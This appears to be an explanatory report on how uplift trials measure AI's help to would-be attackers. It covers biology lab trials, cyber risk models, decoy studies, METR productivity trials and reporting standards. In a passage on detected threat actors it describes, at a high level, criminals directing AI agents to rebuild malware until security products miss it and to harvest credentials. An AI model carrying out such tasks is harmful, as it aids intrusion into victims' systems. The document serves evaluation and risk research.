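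| | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | – |
| AI raises success only | 10 | 2.84% | 0.284 | 1.42 times |
| AI also triples attempts | 30 | 2.84% | 0.852 | 4.26 times |
| The same, but newcomers are less able | 30 | 1.28% | 0.384 | 1.92 times |

From the trial alone, one would expect a 42% increase, while the third case gives a more than fourfold increase. But that case assumes the 20 newcomers are as capable as the ten people who would have tried anyway. People who try only because AI makes the task look easy may well be worse at it. If the newcomers succeed 0.5% of the time even with AI, as in the last row, the total less than doubles.

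Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a fuller version for nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiply the number of actors by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They define "volume uplift" as

(actors × attempts per actor, with AI) / (actors × attempts per actor, without AI),

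and "efficacy uplift" as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. A trial can estimate only efficacy uplift.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate the experts. No single factor accounted for most of the added risk across the nine models, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

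The spread of the experts' estimates is more informative. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. But the data on quantities are also poor, since attackers reveal little about failed attempts and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The simulated experts' probability estimates were, on average, within 6% of the human experts', but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. So the terms that uplift trials leave out are also among the most uncertain.

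### Rare capable users and remaining obstacles

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 would-be actors are novices with no chance of success, with or without AI. The other ten have relevant training, and AI raises each one's chance from 5% to 30%. If everyone tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.5 to 3, but the average chance of success would rise by only 0.25 percentage points.

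A trial that recruited only novices would find no effect. A trial that drew participants from all thousand people would need roughly 9,000 participants, more than the group contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would learn far more by recruiting people with training similar to that of the ten, if they knew which training mattered.

AI can also have a large effect on one task without making anyone more likely to complete the whole project. Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a series of necessary steps:

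chance of success = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 given step 1 × chance of step 3 given step 2, and so on.

Suppose a project requires a workable plan and then skilled practical work. Without AI, 100 out of 1,000 people can make the plan, and ten of those can do the practical work. With AI, 400 can make the plan. If a tenth of them can do the practical work, 40 people succeed. But if the only people with the practical skill are the ten who could plan without AI, there are still only ten successes, and the success rate among people with a workable plan falls from 10% to 2.5%. An analyst who assumed the rate would stay at 10% would predict four times as many successes as actually occur.

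The gain in planning could still matter later. If a machine took over the practical work, AI's help with planning would mean 400 successes instead of 100. Similarly, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining general AI systems with specialised biological tools may create capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test either one alone, because each might supply a step that the other lacks.

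### Testing the stand-ins

Security researchers can choose stand-ins who have a threat actor's skills, because some people break into networks for a living with the owners' permission. For *The Tularosa Study* (2019), Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited 132 of these professional testers, mainly to learn whether decoys slow down an intruder. A decoy is a fake machine that raises an alarm when someone interacts with it. Each tester worked alone for two days and attacked a different simulated office network each day.

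In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) reports that everyone who faced decoys set off an alarm before breaking into a real machine. About 52% of their commands went to decoys. Half of the 100 machines were decoys, so this is about what we would expect from people who couldn't tell decoys from real machines.

The researchers also gave the testers psychological tests and compared the scores with existing data on other groups. The testers did not differ significantly from college students in abstract reasoning or working memory. But they were more decisive than a sample of undergraduates, and they enjoyed hard thinking more than a sample of Mechanical Turk workers did. They also averaged eight years' experience in cybersecurity. Students may therefore be poor substitutes for professionals mainly because they lack experience. The students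 did not attack the same network, however, so the study can't show how different the results would have been with students.

It is even harder to say how well the professionals represent criminals. They scored higher than a large sample of internet users on agreeableness, which includes trust and compliance. Ferguson-Walter mentions trust in authority and rule-breaking as traits that might separate professional testers from illegal hackers. If criminals are less agreeable than most people, the professionals match them worse on this trait than the general public does, though much better on skill.

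Recruited participants and real threat actors overlap. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies involved.

The experiment's conditions probably made decoys look more effective than they would be against a patient attacker. More than 70% of the testers usually worked in teams, and only 12% said a typical job lasted one or two days. Ferguson-Walter thinks the time limit made many of them less cautious. No defenders were watching the network, and there was no penalty for making noise. In an earlier pilot, a team of three experts read the decoy system's user guide in advance and avoided detection, although they had to use slower and older methods. That is only one team, but it suggests that time and preparation matter.

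To test whether recruited participants can stand in for real attackers, researchers could give students, professional penetration testers and people convicted of hacking the same network, with and without decoys. If the decoys slowed all three groups by the same proportion, students would be good enough for measuring the effect of decoys, even if they were much worse at breaking in. Researchers could test the effect of AI assistance in the same way. Either test would still leave out hackers who have never been caught, who may be more careful or luckier than those with convictions.

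### Threat actors who were detected

AI companies can directly observe some threat actors who use their services. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, among other things. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software and to rebuild the software until it was no longer detected. In another, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

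Unlike the participants in the biology trials, these threat actors had agents carry out much of the operation instead of just asking a chatbot for advice. Cost did not always limit them either, since one attacker used a victim's stolen access to an AI service for about three weeks.

Anthropic concludes that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks, and that individuals ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This comparison relies on its analysts' judgement, since nobody ran the same campaigns without AI. It is also hard to tell how much skill the attackers already had. The cases are good evidence that AI can do much of the work in a serious attack, but weaker evidence that a beginner could have directed one.

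The cases also include only actors who used Claude, whom Anthropic detected and then chose to write about. Anthropic says the published cases aren't typical and are among the most notable and novel it has found. Choosing such cases makes people who misuse Claude look more capable than they usually are, because it leaves out clumsy failures. But the cases also exclude people who were careful enough to avoid detection, and everyone who used another company's model or ran an open one privately.

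Independent police investigations could help show how much misuse a company misses. Suppose police uncover 50 break-ins in which the attackers used Claude, and Anthropic had already detected ten of them. If police were equally likely to find any of these break-ins, Anthropic would be detecting about 20%. But the company passes intelligence to the authorities, so police are more likely to find the cases it already knows about, and the true share would be lower than 20%.

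The biological cases raise the question of whether novices are the right people to study. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, all five involved researchers whose work could aid the development of biological weapons. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* puts this more strongly, describing scientists who were using AI to create potential weapons, but adds that vaccine research can look much the same. The cases are a reason to run trials with trained biologists, but they don't show that scientists are more dangerous than novices, because a novice who gives up after the first refusal is unlikely to become a case study.

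### Whether a trial can supply an upper bound

Some features of uplift trials favour the participants, so one might treat the results as close to an upper bound on the danger. Participants in the Active Site trial had unrestricted models, some training and a free laboratory, and some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience writing prompts. If people with these advantages fail, a lone novice who must get around the safeguards and buy equipment in secret should do no better.

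The argument is reasonable for that novice, using the same models for about the same time, but it doesn't cover someone with more training, a team or a year to work. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The METR researcher says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and points out that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues adds that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody tested.

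A trial with volunteers can set an upper bound on what a particular kind of threat actor could do if the participants are at least as well placed in every respect that matters. It can't do this for threat actors as a whole, because the most dangerous may be better than the participants in ways that researchers can't foresee. Teams of trained biologists with six months, unrestricted models and an engineer to build tools for them would meet the condition for most lone novices and perhaps for some small groups. If these teams failed at a simplified and harmless version of the task, that would be much stronger evidence that such actors would fail than the failure of undergraduates working alone, though it still wouldn't set a limit for a state programme.

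Chance also limits what any trial can rule out. If none of 77 participants succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a thousand attempts would produce about 38 successes. To bring the upper bound below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 participants and no successes, which is unrealistic for a laboratory trial lasting weeks.

For rare disasters, knowing why people fail is more useful than knowing how often they fail. If every team got stuck at the same step, even with unlimited help from the model, researchers would have grounds to expect other people to get stuck there too. They could then retest that step with each new model or tool, which would cost much less than repeating the whole trial.

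## Using results after models and users have changed

Every uplift result depends on which model was tested, how much practice its users had, and which other tools of the time it was compared with. All three can change before anyone acts on the result, as the dates of the Active Site biology trial show.

| Date | What happened | Months since the trial ended |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | 153 novices work in the laboratory, half of them with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other leading models | – |
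| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the results | 6 |
| November 2026 | Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models avoid several mistakes that misled the participants, but nobody has yet repeated the trial | 15 |
| December 2026 | People use newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 16 |

According to the METR researcher who helped run the trial, four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so a trial like this can't be ready in time for the release of the model it tests.

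The 6.6% success rate without AI should stay useful for a while, because new model releases don't make beginners better at handling cells. The 5.2% success rate with AI will go out of date sooner, because it was measured with models that have since been replaced.

### Skill now and skill after years of practice

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners in July and August 2025, while the biology trial was running. They approached 53 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and 16 agreed. The 16 studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, but only three had more than 1,000. Just one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews are a better guide to independent research than to companies' own trials.

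One practitioner said that people often confuse two questions: how well people can use AI for a task now, and how well they would do if a company released the model and they then spent a few years getting better at using AI. A trial with new users measures current performance, but someone deciding whether a release is safe often needs to know how well people would do after those years of practice.

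A model's average effect can change greatly as more users become skilled. Suppose a model raises the success rate of skilled users by 20 percentage points and that of everyone else by 2. If a fifth of users are skilled, the average gain is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 points. If four-fifths become skilled, the average gain rises to 16.4 points.

The second question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download a copy and practise with it indefinitely. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, and most users will have moved to a newer one within a few years anyway.

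### Developers who won't work without AI

As people come to depend on AI, fewer will agree to work without it, which changes who takes part in a trial. METR had this problem when it repeated its study of programmers.

The first trial used data from February to June 2025. Fortune reports that the trial's 16 experienced developers expected AI to speed up their work, but METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. Returning developers now appeared to take 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

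At face value, AI went from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up by about the same amount. METR thinks AI probably helps them more than it did in early 2025, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much more. Some developers declined to take part, and others held back tasks. One told METR that they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take them 20 hours. One participant also finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

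*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* supports METR's view that the missing tasks lowered the estimated speedup. For tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the estimate was 12%, twice the overall figure.

This kind of selection can make the measured benefit of AI fall while the true benefit rises. Suppose that 30% of developers are enthusiasts. In the first year, AI saves them 10% of their time and saves everyone else nothing. Everyone takes part, and the trial shows the true average of 3%. In the second year, AI saves the enthusiasts 40% and everyone else 2%, so the true average is 13.4%. But the enthusiasts now refuse to work without AI and stay out of the trial, so it shows only 2%. Reweighting can't correct this, because the second sample contains no enthusiasts.

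METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less realistic than their own projects. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

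Biology trials could face the same difficulty. A student who uses AI for all their coursework may not want to risk being assigned to eight weeks without it, or may join and use it anyway. If the true effect of AI grew from 10 points to 13, while the share of the control group secretly using it grew from 5% to 30%, the measured effect would fall from 9.5 points to 9.1.

### What the model is compared with

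Trials often compare people using AI with people using only the internet, but a developer may care more about whether a new model is more dangerous than those already available. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison shifts so gradually that nobody notices how far capabilities have advanced.

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, and that three successive models raise the rate to 10%, 15% and 20%. Each model adds only 5 points to the previous rate, but success is now four times as common as with the internet alone.

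The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Beam is an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, which rates its effect on the risk from biological weapons as "Limited". The rating means that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or add materially to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. Beam scored 48.5% on a 200-question molecular biology test, where 33% is enough to beat the median expert. But it ranked eighth of the 13 open models tested, and the leader, Kimi K3, scored 59.3%.

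A few years ago, a developer might have argued that a model was safe because it did worse than experts on such tests. Beam would fail that standard, but it does well in a comparison with other open models. The second comparison is reasonable, since withholding Beam would achieve little if anyone could download Kimi K3 instead. But if every developer relies on that comparison, the total danger can keep growing without any single release seeming to matter. Governments therefore also need an up-to-date comparison with no AI.

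### What gets lost in the summary

Decision-makers often see only a short account of a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to tell from a company's model report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned a whole project. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

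Two proposed standards address the use of results after models and users have changed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria cover benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks given to a model, and an appendix adds provisional advice on uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines for trials with human participants.

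| | STREAM | The 33 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | State which features the sample was meant to have, and how the study defined a term such as "novice" | Define the population by expertise and AI literacy, justify the choice, and compare the sample with it |
| Recruitment | Explain how people were recruited, and describe their age, education and experience | State the eligibility criteria, and define who counts as enrolled and as having completed the study |
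| AI skill | Report previous experience and any training | Measure AI literacy beforehand and balance the groups on it |
| Limits | Say what the study was too small to show, and explore how a convenience sample may have affected the results | Say when the findings should not be extrapolated |

STREAM's advice about stand-ins for threat actors is more useful. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company's own employees may be more technically skilled than many threat actors, and that people with security clearance may know much more about the subject. The 33 guidelines are stricter about defining the target population and comparing the sample with it.

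One of the guidelines fits safety research badly. It recommends treating a new claim about AI's effects as established only if the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. This makes false claims less likely, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the trial tests whether AI helps people make a biological weapon, missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm. The framework's developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

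Their template for stating a result is useful, though. For the biology trial, it would give something like "Among 153 novices near Boston, over eight weeks, access to the leading models of mid-2025 changed the share completing three core laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9) compared with the internet alone." If someone shortens this to "AI doesn't help novices", a reader in December 2026 can't tell that the finding concerns older models.

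Company reports meet these standards only in part. McCaslin and colleagues use Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models as an example. They say the report's controlled trial on acquiring bioweapons can be valuable, but less so if outsiders can't examine the method. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists only descriptive ratios for that trial, and no statistical method for Anthropic's eight-person laboratory study.

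Reflection reports the number of questions, the scoring rule and the number of runs for its molecular biology test, and warns that the scores don't show whether Beam would improve anyone's laboratory work. But it doesn't report two things that STREAM calls for, which are how many experts the human comparison was based on and what score would have counted as evidence for or against a dangerous capability.

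### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can ask a developer to keep one version of a model available for the whole study. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups can remain fair, but the result describes a changing product. Using a fixed version prevents this, but it requires the developer's cooperation, and the model may be out of date by the end of the study.

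Retesting an old model could help researchers separate the effect of better models from the effect of changes in users. Suppose a 2025 model adds 5 points to novices' success in 2025 and 9 points in a new trial in 2027, while a 2027 model adds 15 points in the new trial. If the two trials recruit similar people and use the same tasks, about 4 points of the 10-point rise come from changes in users and their circumstances, and 6 from the better model. Without retesting the old model, researchers would see only the rise from 5 to 15.

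Training participants helps a trial measure what people could do with practice. But it takes time, and a few hours can't replace years of experience. It also makes the sample less representative of the untrained public. McCaslin and colleagues warn that training only the AI group could also teach that group some biology, and suggest that training both groups might avoid this imbalance.

The METR researcher proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, or continuously if necessary, with new participants joining as new models appear. Benchmarks would be used to evaluate models released between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost to develop, and the researcher considers finding skilled staff a greater obstacle than cost. Most costs are fixed, so testing several models in one trial is cheaper than running a separate trial for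 each. But if participants can use all the models, as they could in 2025, researchers can't tell from the trial which one helped.

Making each trial smaller would save less than it seems, because smaller trials are less likely to detect an effect. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it, a trial the size of Active Site's, with about 150 people, has a better than 90% chance of finding a significant difference. If those people were split into three trials of 50, each trial would have only about a 37% chance. Repeated trials of the original size would probably detect large changes but would usually miss a doubling from a low rate.

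Companies often release products in stages, which one practitioner called an underused source of experiments. If a company gives a new model to some regions before others for reasons unrelated to the users, researchers can compare the two groups. Nobody has to volunteer or agree to give anything up, which avoids METR's recruitment problem. But the comparison is usually between a new model and an old one, and people still waiting can use a competitor's product.

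A staged release could work well for studying productivity or reliance on an assistant's advice, but it is a poor way to study rare misuse. If one user in ten million attempted something dangerous, two groups of a million users each would probably include nobody who did. If someone did succeed, researchers would have detected the danger by allowing the harm to happen.

Forecasts are much cheaper than trials. Before the biology results came out, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a large disease outbreak in 2028 caused by people, accidentally or deliberately. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Of the 65 forecasters who then learned the real result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median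 fell to 0.2%.

Recording such forecasts in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But the forecasts don't show how dangerous AI is. A quarter of the forecasters had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. The trial changed the median forecast by much less than that, because most of the disagreement was about things the trial didn't measure.

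Simulated participants are useful mainly for pilots. One practitioner suggested having AI agents try a study first, which could reveal confusing instructions or a loophole in the scoring before anyone pays 150 people to take part. Paskov and colleagues say that agents should complement human participants, not replace them. In the British medical trial described earlier, simulated patients poorly predicted how real people used a chatbot, and an agent can't show how a nervous beginner handles a pipette.

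### Raising concern and ruling out danger

Governments and developers have started to build such evidence into their rules. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and that laws in New York and California require companies to report on their safety evaluations. Developers have set their own risk thresholds. If an evaluation suggests a model may have crossed one, the developer can add safeguards, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, or delay the release.

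McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether a result could "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what score would do so, and whether they chose that score before or after running the test. Raising concern is usually easier than ruling out danger. If novices do much better at a realistic task with AI, that is a reason to worry about people like them, even if nobody knows how experts would do. To rule out a danger, researchers must exclude any effect large enough to matter, even for the most capable people who might misuse the model.

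When models scored below experts on benchmarks, evaluators could infer that they were unlikely to be much help with the hardest parts of a project. The METR researcher points out that this reasoning no longer works, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But high scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, since novices with access to o3 did poorly in the laboratory that summer.

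Reassuring results also go out of date faster than alarming ones. If the 2025 trial had found a large benefit, that would still be a good reason for concern in December 2026, because newer models are generally more capable and people have had more practice. A finding of little benefit is reassuring only about the models and users of 2025. However, if a developer has since strengthened a model's safeguards, an alarming result from a trial with the safeguards switched off would overstate what most people could get from the model.

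A decision may also depend on who is likely to misuse the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups and levels of expertise. A state programme may gain proportionally less from AI than a novice, but a small improvement to the programme could have larger consequences.

How much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model also depends on whether it can restrict the model afterward. The METR researcher argues that a company can sometimes release a closed model before a trial is complete, if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can tighten safeguards should the trial reveal a problem. Those safeguards should be ready by then, since they can take months to build. This approach doesn't work for an open-weight model like Beam, because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.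 The developer therefore needs the evidence before release, and that evidence has to account for what users might later learn to do with the model.
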